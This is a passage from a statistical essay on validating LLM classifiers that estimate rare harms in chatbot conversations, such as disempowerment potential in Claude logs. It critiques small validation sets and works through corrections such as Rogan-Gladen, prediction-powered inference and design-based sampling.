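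Pinterest compares its classifier's results with the majority vote of three people, and doesn't release a new measure until the two are close enough. With only one person's labels, nobody can tell whether a mismatch is the classifier's error or the result of that person's unusual standard.

Finally, researchers should report errors separately for each label, at the threshold that defines the published rate. In the security study, precision ranged from 93% for one category to 13% for another, a difference that an average would have hidden. This was partly because the classifier confused neighbouring categories. If the published rate counts only severe cases, researchers should report how well the classifier separates severe cases from all others.

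### How Sharma and colleagues tested their classifier

Sharma and colleagues took English conversations from Claude users who had submitted feedback. They used an early version of their classifiers to select a mix of severity levels, including extra conversations that the classifiers rated severe. One person then rated 50 conversations on the three kinds of disempowerment potential and the four amplifying factors, which gave 350 ratings. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

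| Compared with the human rating | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same level | 260 (74.29%) | 265 (75.71%) |
| One level away | 77 | 51 |
| Two or three levels away | 13 | 34 |
| Same level or one away | 337 (96.29%) | 316 (90.29%) |

The main analysis used Opus because it made fewer large mistakes, although Sonnet matched the person's labels slightly more often. This is a reasonable choice for a four-level scale, but not necessarily for counting severe cases, because the table doesn't show which model was better at recognising them.

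The 350 ratings in the test also may not be independent, because a long, confusing conversation could cause errors on several of its seven ratings. The margin of error for the 74% figure is about 5 percentage points if all the ratings are independent, but about 12 points if the classifier gets all seven ratings of a conversation either right or wrong together. Each label, such as reality distortion, has only 50 ratings.

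The bigger problem is that the test is too small to show whether the false alarm rate is low enough. After screening, Opus rated 110,233 conversations and found severe reality distortion potential in about 1,140. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations, that would be about 1,100 false alarms, nearly the whole published count. Suppose 40 of the 50 test conversations were not severe and Opus got all 40 right. Its false alarm rate could still be as high as 3 / 40 = 7.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 non-severe conversations with no false alarms.

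The researchers also didn't weight the result to correct for oversampling severe cases, so the 74% doesn't apply to ordinary traffic. The test covered only English, although the main sample wasn't limited to English.

None of this shows that the classifier is bad. Given how much the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed, a second person might also have matched the first on only three quarters of the ratings, but with one labeller there is no way to know. The researchers also developed the codebook partly by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 ask a researcher where to draw the line between levels. If that researcher also labelled the test conversations, the 74% partly measures how well Claude learned one person's views.

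The check on actualized disempowerment was weaker still. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the prompts until the output matched their judgments of a handful of positive examples. They argue that this makes it reasonably safe to assume few false alarms, because an error-prone classifier would have flagged many harmless conversations in the larger dataset where they found those examples.

This argument has some force but proves less than it seems to, because any classifier that flags few conversations has a low false alarm rate, even if every flag is wrong. The published rate for actualized reality distortion is 0.048%, or about 720 conversations. If all 720 were false alarms, the false alarm rate would still be only 0.048%. Readers need to know the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct, and it can't be estimated from a few examples that were also used to shape the prompt.

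### Why "within one level" flatters a classifier

Sharma and colleagues report in their main text that over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of the human's. That standard is easy to meet. If none, mild, moderate and severe were equally common in a test set, a program that always answered "moderate" would be within one level on 75% of conversations, because only the "none" conversations are further away. It would match the exact level on only 25%.

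Opus scored well above 75%, so its labels clearly depended on the text. But the measure counts a mistake as fully correct even when it directly changes the headline figure. Suppose people would rate 1,000 conversations as follows, and the classifier's only mistake is to rate ten moderate conversations as severe.

| | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
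| Classifier | 900 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The classifier's label is always within one level of the correct one and matches it exactly in 99% of conversations, but the classifier labels twice as many conversations severe as there really are.

A similar mistake could easily matter in the real data. Opus rated about 7,200 conversations as having moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and about 1,140 of those as severe. If half of the 1,140 were really moderate, the published rate would fall from 0.076% to 0.038%. Opus would only have to rate about one in twelve of the truly moderate conversations one level too high for this to happen. In the validation test, 77 of its 350 ratings were one level off, though the paper doesn't report how many of those were too high.

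Measures that give partial credit for near misses are useful when a study reports average severity, since confusing moderate with severe is a smaller error than confusing none with severe. When a study counts severe cases, only errors that cross the line between moderate and severe affect the count. A two-by-two table of severe and non-severe labels would take less space than the paper's chart of accuracy by category.

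### Testing a screener against another model

Sharma and colleagues tested their screener, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 5,000 conversations from user feedback. They ran both Haiku and the full classifier on all of them, then checked how many conversations Haiku would have removed even though the full classifier rated them moderate or severe.

| Conversations, as rated by the full classifier | Removed by the screener |
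|---|---|
| Moderate or severe disempowerment potential | 11.70% |
| Moderate or severe amplifying factor | 9.01% |
| Either of these | 12.07% |
| All 5,000 | 78.4% |

This is a much larger test than the one with 50 conversations, but the reference labels came from Claude Opus 4.5, not people. It shows how much the screener changed the result Opus would have given alone. It can't show how many true cases both models missed.

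Suppose people would find 100 true cases in a large sample. The main classifier would detect 80 of them if it were run on the whole sample, and the screener passes 72 of those 80. In a test like this one, the screener would appear to keep 90% of cases, although the two models together find only 72%. The 20 cases that the main classifier would miss don't affect the test result, whether or not the screener passes them.

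*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), which describes a cheaper version of Pinterest's system, explains that when researchers adjust a cheap model to match an expensive one, comparing the two doesn't reveal the errors they share. Haiku and Opus are both Claude models, so they may well overlook the same indirect hints. To find such cases, people would have to label some of the conversations that the screener removed.

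The screener also dropped mild cases more often than moderate or severe ones, so the study probably undercounts mild potential more than severe potential, compared with what Opus would have found alone. The test used rated conversations, so it may not show how well the screener handles ordinary traffic, where worrying conversations may be less obvious.

### Conversations that people can't read

Anthropic's researchers had good reason not to read the conversations in the main sample, because someone who tells Claude about an abusive husband or a suicide plan may not want a researcher to read that conversation, even for a study meant to protect people like them.

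This protection makes it impossible to draw the ideal validation set. The pipeline's summaries don't solve this, because Opus wrote them. If Opus mistook a novelist's dialogue for a delusion, its summary would probably describe a delusion too.

Companies can get around the problem in a few ways, each with a drawback. They could ask a random sample of users, including many whose conversations the classifier had flagged, for permission to read a conversation. People with painful or embarrassing conversations would probably refuse most often. Public collections such as WildChat need no new permission, but their users differ from those of the ordinary apps. Researchers can also invite people to donate their chat histories, as the four-country study below did.

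Permission from even a modest number of users would help. If 300 users let clinicians read conversations that Opus had labelled severe, and the clinicians agreed in 150 cases, precision would be roughly 50% among people willing to share. The figure for all users could be higher or lower, but the result would still be better evidence of the severe rate than 50 feedback conversations are.

### Consistency and accuracy

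A language model can give the same answers every time and still be wrong. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) measured both consistency and accuracy in a study of VERA-MH, an automated safety test from the mental health company Spring Health. In VERA-MH, one AI model plays a user, a chatbot replies, and another model judges the chatbot. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed a risk of suicide and guided the user to human help. Four AI models then rated the same conversations with the same instructions. All figures in the table are Krippendorff's alpha.

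| Model used as judge | Agreement with itself over five runs | Agreement with the clinicians' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Agreement was 0.78 among the four models and 0.77 among individual clinicians. Each model's labels agreed much more across its own repeated runs than with those of the clinicians or the other models. A researcher who had only rerun GPT-4o would have found agreement of 0.98 and might have thought the labels almost perfect.

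GPT-4o behaved much like another clinician, which is a good result. When Bentley and colleagues treated it as one more rater alongside the clinicians, agreement was 0.76, compared with 0.77 for a typical clinician. GPT-4o's higher score of 0.81 doesn't show that it was a better judge, because that score measures agreement with the clinicians' majority vote, which removes some individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with.

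High overall agreement can also hide a judge's failure to catch serious cases. The judges caught between 77.4% and 84.9% of the chatbot behaviour that a majority of clinicians rated as having a high potential for harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the least despite having the highest overall agreement, while GPT-5.2 caught the most despite its lower agreement. Choosing the judge with the highest alpha would therefore have been a poor way to count dangerous replies.

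GPT-4o was also too harsh on some aspects of safety and too lenient on others. It was harsher than the clinicians about whether chatbots guided users to human care, and more lenient about whether chatbots kept to the limits of an AI. Overall, it gave a more severe rating than the clinicians in 6.6% of comparisons and a less severe one in another 6.6%. These errors balance in the total, but a study that reported each aspect separately would have got several wrong.

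These results don't carry over directly to ordinary logs. About 24% of the clinicians' ratings indicated a high potential for harm, so the harmful cases were hundreds of times more common than severe cases are in Claude traffic. The clinicians also found the simulated users' way of communicating only somewhat realistic. Both the clinicians and the researchers worked for Spring Health.

Bentley and colleagues also advise against using a single model to judge itself. GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians' majority most closely on its own conversations (0.92) and least on those with Gemini 3 (0.71). The clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o's conversations, so this isn't clear evidence of favouritism. Self-judging is still a fair concern about Sharma and colleagues' study, in which Claude models judged conversations with Claude. Having another company's model label a sample of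 those conversations would help, if privacy rules allowed it.

Agreement between different models can be misleading too. In *How Do I ...?*, Neagu, Messer and colleagues (2026) had 11 models sort students' questions to chatbots using four sets of categories from earlier research. The categories included asking how to do something and asking for a definition. Three people who knew the learning platform labelled a random tenth of the questions from one of the two courses.

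| Labellers | Mean Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| 11 models, all questions from that course | 0.570 |
| 11 models, questions that people also labelled | 0.532 |
| Three people, same questions | 0.472 |
| Models and people together | 0.517 |

Adding people lowered agreement, but Neagu and colleagues say that people's lower consistency doesn't make them less correct. Student questions are often ambiguous. When one student asked why they couldn't use a drag force in a calculation, six models chose one category and five chose another, while the three people each chose a different category. Models that learned from similar text may settle on the same interpretation even if it isn't the best one.

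In the other course, all 11 models agreed on a wrong label for one question. One set of categories had a label called "interface", for questions about how to use the learning software. A student asked to see the "backend API" for a piece of code, and every model chose "interface", because an API is an interface between programs. A codebook for harm could easily cause the same problem with words like "attachment" or "dependence", which also have technical meanings.

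### A study that reports a weak label

*How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) contains one of the more candid validation reports. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella analysed 202,590 conversations that 1,252 people were paid to donate. They used a model to sort conversations by whether the user was mainly asking for information, giving the chatbot a task, or "expressing" (sharing emotions, statements and reflections).

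One of the two researchers labelled about 50 conversations from each country without seeing the model's answers. After they dropped a few ambiguous ones, 194 remained. Overall accuracy was 81% and Cohen's kappa was 0.55. For the expressing label alone, recall was 0.78 and precision was 0.35, so the model found most of the true cases, but almost two thirds of the conversations it flagged did not belong under that label.

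The classifier flagged about 0.78 / 0.35 = 2.2 times as many conversations as the person did. The researchers call the raw share of expressing conversations an upper bound, and repeat this in their list of limitations. They explain that people often describe their situation before asking for something, as when a user lists symptoms and then asks what a medicine does. The person usually labelled such a conversation by the request, while the classifier often labelled it by the disclosure.

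This is more useful than a single accuracy figure because it shows readers which result to distrust and in which direction it is wrong. The same paper reports a kappa of 0.82 for whether a conversation was about work, coursework or personal matters, so not all of its measurements are in doubt. For the three-way label that includes expressing, kappa varied across countries from 0.44 in Nigeria to 0.72 in Brazil, which suggests that comparing them needs extra care.

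The report still has weaknesses. The standard is one person's labels, and that person read the Urdu and Portuguese conversations in translation. The expressing figures also rest on few conversations. For example, they are consistent with the classifier flagging 40 conversations, being right about 14 and missing another four. With those counts, the precision could be anywhere from about 22% to 50%, and the recall from about 55% to 91%. Many readers will see only the sentence in the abstract saying that expressing grew to roughly a fifth or more of conversations in every country, which omits the warning that this is an upper bound.

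### Changing the prompt or the model

A validation result applies only to the model and prompt that were tested. A small change in the prompt's wording can alter how a model applies a label, even if a person would think both versions meant the same thing. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies this by combining five models with five versions of each prompt, which gives 25 labellers for the same task.

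Researchers can test several versions of a harm-labelling prompt before they publish a rate. Suppose five reasonable versions flag 60, 70, 76, 90 and 140 of the same 100,000 conversations. The usual 95% interval for the middle result is about 61 to 95, so one version falls just below it and another far above it. Publishing only the middle result would hide that the prompt's wording affects the count more than sampling error does. Human labels may show that some versions are better than others, but if several do equally well, the researcher should report the full range of their results.

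A researcher who wants a certain result can try different models and prompts until one produces it. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested comparisons in which there was no real difference between the groups. In 94.4% of them, at least one of the model and prompt combinations it tried produced a statistically significant difference. The paper recommends choosing the combinations in advance and reporting the results of all of them. This would also protect honest researchers, who may stop revising a prompt when the answer looks right to them.

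Some tests of prompt sensitivity are too weak to be reassuring. Neagu and colleagues shuffled the order of the category definitions for three of their models, found statistically significant agreement between the old and new labels, and concluded that the models didn't depend on the order. But a significant result shows only that the two sets of labels agreed more than chance would predict. A classifier could pass that test and still change 10% of its labels, which is far too many for measuring a pattern found in 0.1% of conversations. The number of labels that changed would be much more informative.

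Changing the model can have a larger effect. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 score the same emotionally and ethically sensitive dialogues. Both ranked the chatbots in a similar order, but their scores differed. That difference is tolerable when choosing the best chatbot but not when publishing a prevalence rate, which depends on the judge's threshold. Rankings can also change with the judge, as *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found when it tested judges from different companies on real user conversations. All its judging cost about $157, so expense is not a good reason to avoid trying a second model.

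A company that measures harm every year will almost certainly change its labelling model, because better ones appear and old ones become unavailable. Pinterest's system began with GPT-4-generation models and has since moved to newer ones. Dobi and colleagues keep comparing the classifier with human labels after launch. When a rate rises unexpectedly, they label the same items again and send the ones that most affect the rate to experts before accepting that the rise is real.

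The simplest precaution is to run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations before switching. If the old one flags 76 in 100,000 and the new one flags 95, the change of model alone raises the measured rate by 25%. People should then label a sample of the conversations on which the two models disagree, since the new model may be finding real cases that the old one missed. The company has to do this while it still has both the old model and the conversations. If it keeps a set of human-labelled conversations, with the users' permission, it can test every later model on the same cases.

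## Correcting the rate for labelling errors

Researchers can use human labels to find how often a classifier is wrong and correct the rate they publish. The correction can be very large for a rare pattern. For example, the 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion potential in Claude conversations could become 0.003% or 0.09%, depending on the classifier's error rates, which nobody has measured well.

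### Why false alarms can outnumber true cases

When a pattern is rare, mislabelling even a small share of the harmless conversations can produce more false alarms than there are true cases. In a footnote to its October 2025 estimates, OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test that catches 99% of sick people would have to give a correct negative result to more than 99.99% of healthy people for at least half of its positive results to be right.

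OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A labeller that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would report the same rate even if no message contained such signs. In the post that gives this estimate, OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected its figures for false alarms.

The footnote adds that OpenAI has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. For a prevalence figure, false alarms and missed cases partly cancel:

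flagged share = true rate × recall / precision

A classifier with 60% recall and 60% precision gives the right rate, although it misses 40% of the cases and 40% of its flags are wrong. Researchers can't count on the errors cancelling out like this, so they need to measure both kinds.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The share of correct answers in that paper corresponds to the share of harmful conversations here.

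The flagged conversations come from two groups, the true cases that the classifier catches and the harmless conversations that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

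true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Since 1 − specificity is the false alarm rate, the numerator is the observed rate minus the false alarm rate. The denominator is the sensitivity minus the false alarm rate, and dividing by it corrects for missed cases. If a classifier flags 28 of 1,000 conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20 in 990, or 2.02%, the corrected rate is (2.8% − 2.02%) / (80% − 2.02%) = 1%, which is the true rate in this example.

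Lee and colleagues also work out when the raw rate is too high. This happens whenever the true rate is below

(1 − specificity) / (2 − specificity − sensitivity)

If a classifier has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99.9%, false alarms outnumber missed cases when the true rate is below 0.66%, and the reverse holds above it. Even a very good classifier will therefore usually overestimate a rate of one in a thousand.

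The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a standard measure of test quality known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmless conversations as often as harmful ones. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a J of only 0.094 for one judge grading a model's answers to biology questions. An error of one percentage point in that judge's observed rate would become about 11 points after correction.

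The formula can also give an impossible negative rate if the classifier flags a smaller share of conversations than the assumed false alarm rate. Suppose it flags 1.03% of conversations, has a sensitivity of 85%, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless conversations in a validation test. The corrected rate is then −0.56%.

A corrected rate below zero doesn't prove that there are no cases. If it is slightly below zero, sampling error in the main sample or the validation set may explain it, and researchers can report zero with the upper end of the interval. If it is far below zero, the validation conversations were probably harder to label than those in the main sample. A classifier that flags only 1.03% of all conversations, including the true cases, can't be wrongly flagging 1.5% of the harmless ones.

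### Working through the 0.076% figure

Claude Opus 4.5 found severe reality distortion potential in about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations that passed Sharma and colleagues' screener, or 1.03%. The correction should start from this rate because Opus could mislabel only conversations that passed the screener.

Suppose that Opus catches 85% of the severe cases it reads and has a specificity of 99.5%. The calculation has three steps:

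1. The corrected share of screened-in conversations is (1.034% − 0.5%) / (85% − 0.5%) = 0.632%.
2. That share of 110,233 is about 697 conversations.
3. Dividing by all 1,499,397 sampled conversations gives 0.046%.

The table repeats this for two other values of specificity, keeping sensitivity at 85%.

| Specificity | True cases among the 1,140 flags | False alarms | All true cases, including missed ones | Rate over all conversations | Rate if the screener misses 11.7% of cases |
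|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,031 | 109 | 1,213 | 0.081% | 0.092% |
| 99.5% | 592 | 548 | 697 | 0.046% | 0.053% |
| 99% | 38 | 1,102 | 45 | 0.0030% | 0.0034% |

These are illustrations rather than corrected estimates, because the 85% is an assumption and the study's validation set of 50 conversations can't distinguish between the three rows. The 11.7% comes from the screener's test against Opus, and dividing by 1 − 0.117 raises each rate by about 13%.

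A specificity of 99% would mean that only about 3% of the flags were right. Specificity falls by less than one percentage point from the top row to the bottom one, but this cuts the corrected rate by a factor of 27. Sensitivity matters much less. With specificity fixed at 99.5%, lowering sensitivity from 95% to 70% raises the corrected rate only from 0.042% to 0.057%.

### Could nearly all the flags be false alarms?

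A sceptic can object that the false alarm rate may be higher than the published rate. Even a careful person might misread more than one harmless conversation in 1,000 as deeply manipulative, especially if the user was asking for advice. "Severe" also has a fuzzy boundary, and there are probably many borderline cases for each clear one.

The screener reduces the number of false alarms, but does not eliminate them, by limiting how many conversations Opus reads. If Opus had read all 1.5 million conversations and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would have produced about 1,500 false alarms, more than the total number of flags. Because it read only 110,233, the same error rate would produce about 110. For every flag to be a false alarm, Opus would have to wrongly flag about 1% of the conversations it read.

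But the screener mostly removes conversations that hardly anyone would misread, such as requests for code. The rest include arguments with partners, medical worries and spiritual questions, and an error rate of 1% on them is plausible. Sharma and colleagues suggest the screener may reduce false positives, but say they did not formally evaluate this.

Borderline conversations can still produce most of the false alarms. Of the conversations that passed the screen, Opus rated about 6,000 as moderate and about 103,000 as mild or none. Suppose those ratings are broadly right, but Opus wrongly rates 5% of moderate conversations and 0.1% of the milder ones as severe. It would raise about 300 false alarms among the moderate conversations and about 100 among the others, although the others are 17 times as numerous. The overall false alarm rate would be 0.37%, and about a third of the 1,140 flags would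 be wrong.

The objection is plausible but unproven, because the published evidence doesn't establish whether most of the flags are right or wrong.

### What would settle it

One way to limit the false alarm rate is to have people find conversations that are not severe, then check that Opus leaves them unflagged. If Opus makes no mistakes on n such conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit for its false alarm rate. The rule comes from asking how high that rate, p, could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms:

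(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Six hundred conversations with no false alarms would therefore put the false alarm rate below 0.5%. If sensitivity is 85%, the true rate over all conversations would then be at least 0.046%.

A single false alarm among the 600 conversations would raise the upper limit on the false alarm rate to 0.8%, and two would raise it to 1.05%. A limit of 1.05% would rule out almost nothing, because the rate can't be much above 1.03% anyway. The 600 also have to be a random selection of non-severe conversations that passed the screener. Adding easy conversations, such as recipe requests, would make Opus look more accurate without testing it on the hard cases.

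Labelling the flagged conversations is much more efficient because they include every false alarm. Suppose people read a random 200 of the 1,140 and agree that 140 are severe. Precision is then 70%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 76%. About 798 of the flags are correct, and these cases alone make up 0.053% of all conversations, with a range of 0.048% to 0.058%.

The 200 readings include 60 false alarms. People would have to read about 19,000 randomly chosen non-severe conversations to find that many.

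To estimate the missed cases, people also need to read some of the 109,093 conversations that Opus rated but did not flag. If they read 1,000 and find two severe cases, each case represents about 109 in the full set, so Opus missed an estimated 218. The total becomes 1,016, or 0.068% of all conversations. But two cases in 1,000 are consistent with about 26 to 790 missed cases, so the rate could be from about 0.055% to 0.106%. The missed cases are the main source of uncertainty, and reading more unflagged conversations would reduce it.

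This plan would cost 1,200 readings, which is modest for a study of 1.5 million conversations, but it would need users' permission.

### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians have developed general methods for combining many machine labels with a few human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe one that gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the machine works. For a prevalence rate, it has four steps:

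1. The classifier labels every conversation in the sample, which gives the flagged share.
2. People label a random selection of the same conversations.
3. For each conversation that people labelled, researchers subtract the classifier's label from the human one. The difference is 0 if they agree, 1 if the classifier missed a case and −1 if it raised a false alarm.
4. Researchers average these differences and add the result to the flagged share.

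Suppose people read a random 2,000 of the 110,233 screened-in conversations. The classifier flagged 20 of them, of which 14 are true cases and six are false alarms, and it missed three other cases. The average difference between the human and classifier labels is (3 − 6) / 2,000 = −0.15%, so the estimated rate for screened-in conversations is 1.03% − 0.15% = 0.88%. Over all 1.5 million conversations, the rate is 0.065%.

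The margin of error combines two parts:

variance = (variance of the classifier's labels) / N + (variance of the differences) / n

Here N is the number of conversations the classifier labelled and n is the number people labelled. Since N is very large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the differences. The interval is narrow if the classifier is usually right, because most differences are then 0, and wider but still correct if the classifier is often wrong.

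A bad classifier can make the interval wider than the one people would get from their own 2,000 labels. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the classifier gets:

estimate = share of cases in the human sample + λ × (flagged share overall − flagged share in the human sample)

Setting λ (lambda) to 0 ignores the classifier, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The procedure chooses the value that makes the variance smallest, which is about 0.69 in the example. The classifier flags a smaller share of the 2,000 conversations than of the whole set (1.00% against 1.03%), so the method raises the estimate from human labels from 0.85% to 0.87%.

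The guarantee requires human labels that were not used to develop the classifier, a condition that *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasises. Otherwise the measured differences, and therefore the correction, will usually be too small.

### Design-based supervised learning

Drawing the human sample at random is inefficient for rare harms, because few of the conversations drawn will be flagged ones, which are the most informative to read. In the example, only 20 of the 2,000 conversations were flagged. Design-based supervised learning lets researchers read more of the flagged conversations without biasing the result. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents the method for social scientists who use language models to label documents. The paper is mainly about regressions, and estimating a prevalence is the simplest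 case.

Researchers first set the probability that people will read each conversation. It can depend on the classifier's label, but they have to know it and it can't be zero for any conversation. They then calculate an adjusted label for every conversation:

adjusted label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of reading

If nobody read the conversation, the adjusted label is the prediction. The average of all the adjusted labels is the estimated rate, and their variance gives the margin of error.

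Suppose people read 200 of the 1,140 flagged conversations, a sampling probability of about 17.5%, and 1,800 of the 109,093 unflagged ones, or 1.65%. They confirm 140 of the flagged conversations and find three missed cases among the unflagged ones. In the simplest version, the prediction is the classifier's own label.

| Conversations | Number | Adjusted label | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, unread | 940 | 1 | 940 |
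| Flagged, confirmed by people | 140 | 1 | 140 |
| Flagged, rejected by people | 60 | 1 − 1 / 0.175 = −4.7 | −282 |
| Unflagged, unread | 107,293 | 0 | 0 |
| Unflagged, people agree | 1,797 | 0 | 0 |
| Unflagged, people find a case | 3 | 1 / 0.0165 = 60.6 | 182 |
| Total | 110,233 | | 980 |

An adjusted label of −4.7 makes sense only as part of the total, because each false alarm that people find stands for 5.7 false alarms among the flagged conversations. The 980 estimated cases are 0.065% of all 1.5 million conversations.

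In the full method, researchers train a second model to predict the human label from the classifier's label and other details, such as the topic. They split the conversations into groups and make the predictions for each group with a model trained on the human labels from the other groups, so that a conversation's own human label doesn't influence its prediction. A poor second model widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

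With 2,000 human labels in each case, the methods give these results.

| Method | Rate over all conversations | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, random sample | 0.062% | ± 0.030 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.065% | ± 0.022 points |
| *PPI++* | 0.064% | ± 0.020 points |
| Design-based, 200 flagged and 1,800 unflagged | 0.065% | ± 0.015 points |

The design-based margin is half the size of the one from human labels alone, and matching it with human labels alone would take four times as many readings. The design-based margin still depends on only three missed cases, which are compatible with about 40 to 530 missed cases among all the unflagged conversations, so the upper end of the interval should be higher. None of the figures in the table includes cases that the screener removed.

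Egami and colleagues tested their method on 17 collections of text, with 100 expert labels for each. In a collection about misinformation, a language model labelled 77.6% of texts correctly, but the prevalence estimated from its uncorrected labels was off by 9 percentage points on average. The 95% intervals from those labels contained the true rate only 0.6% of the time. With the correction, the average error almost disappeared and the intervals contained the true rate 96.2% of the time.

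These results are encouraging, but they come from categories that were much more common than severe harm is in chat logs. If one in 1,000 conversations is a case, people who read a random 100 will find none about 90% of the time. The correction then has no cases to use, and the usual interval will be far too narrow.

### Validation conversations from another source

Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning both need people to label conversations from the population that the rate describes. Under Anthropic's privacy rules, no one may read any conversation in the main sample, so neither method can work there unless the study's design changes.

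The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the validation set to contain a much higher share of harmful conversations than ordinary traffic, provided the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set in which half of the items were correct, and varied the share of correct items in the validation set from 25% to 75%. The correction stayed accurate, while the estimator used in prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two shares differed.

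With rare harms, the difference would be enormous. Suppose researchers validate a classifier on 1,000 severe and 1,000 non-severe conversations. It misses 150 cases and raises five false alarms, so the average difference between the human and machine labels is +7.25%. Adding that to an observed rate of 1.03% gives 8.3%. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the same labels to calculate a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99.5%, and gives 0.63%. (Prediction-powered inference would also work if researchers weighted the labels to match the main sample.)

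But the assumption behind the Rogan–Gladen correction is strong, because specificity depends on which non-cases are in the validation set. In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of moderate conversations and 0.1% of milder ones, for an overall false alarm rate of 0.37%. A validation set with equal numbers of each would give 2.6%. Using that figure would make the corrected rate negative, even though the classifier's false alarm rate for each type of conversation is the same.

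The assumption can also fail when another chatbot writes the replies. Fiedler had the same judge grade biology answers from two models, and the judge's J was 0.09 for one and 0.38 for the other. A company shouldn't assume that error rates measured on one chatbot's conversations apply to another chatbot, or to a later version of the same one.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) find in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, when all the methods are possible, the prediction-powered approach has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen under some conditions. A team that can label a proper random sample should probably use *PPI++* or the design-based method, and Rogan–Gladen is most useful when a team can't label such a sample.

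### An interval that includes validation error

The Wilson interval for Sharma and colleagues' rate of 0.076% runs from 0.072% to 0.081%. The calculation uses only the numbers of flags and conversations, so the interval covers only sampling error and would be the same if every flag were wrong.

An interval for the true rate also has to include uncertainty about the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues base theirs on this formula:

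variance = [p(1 − p) / n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se) / m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n conversations, t is the corrected rate, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The validation set has m₀ non-cases and m₁ cases. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

In the middle row of the Claude illustration, the observed rate is 1.03% and the corrected rate is 0.63% among screened-in conversations. The table shows how the interval depends on the number of non-severe conversations, assuming the 85% sensitivity comes from 100 severe ones.

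| Non-severe conversations in the validation set | False alarms among them | 95% interval for the rate over all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 | 0% to 0.096% |
| 6,000 | 30 | 0.030% to 0.063% |
| 60,000 | 300 | 0.038% to 0.055% |

With 600, uncertainty about specificity accounts for 98% of the variance, and sampling error in the main study accounts for about 1%, so labelling another ten million conversations with Opus would barely change the interval. Even with 60,000 instead of 600, the interval is nearly twice as wide as the Wilson interval.

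The formula also helps researchers decide which conversations to label. Lee and colleagues give an approximate rule for dividing the labelling, which in this example gives about 17 non-severe conversations for every severe one. Validating on equal numbers of each would use far too much of the labelling budget to measure sensitivity.

If the validation set is too small, the correction can make the estimate worse. Fiedler cites a 2003 paper by Greiner that showed this for disease tests. In the Claude example, the raw 1.03% would be too high by 0.40 percentage points. With only 300 non-severe conversations in the validation set, the corrected figure would typically be off by about 0.48 points in either direction. Researchers should still report the corrected figure, because its wide interval shows how uncertain the estimate is, but they shouldn't present it as an improvement on the raw figure.

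Fiedler calculates intervals with the bootstrap, which does not need a separate formula for each design. The researcher draws a new main sample at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, does the same with the validation set, and recalculates the corrected rate. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If users have several conversations each, the researcher should draw users instead of conversations.

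The bootstrap fails when the validation set contains no false alarms. Every redrawn set will also contain none, so the estimated specificity is always 100%. The researcher should then use the rule of three and calculate the harm rate twice, once with a false alarm rate of zero and once with a false alarm rate of 3 / n.

All of these intervals depend on the human labels being correct, which is doubtful for judgments that clinicians disagree on. If one psychiatrist confirms 140 of 200 flagged conversations and another confirms 100, the estimated share of all conversations that are confirmed cases is 0.053% using the first psychiatrist's labels and 0.038% using the second's. This gap is larger than the margin of error around either figure. A study with two or more labellers should therefore correct the rate separately for each labeller and publish all the results.

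## Comparing rates and explaining them

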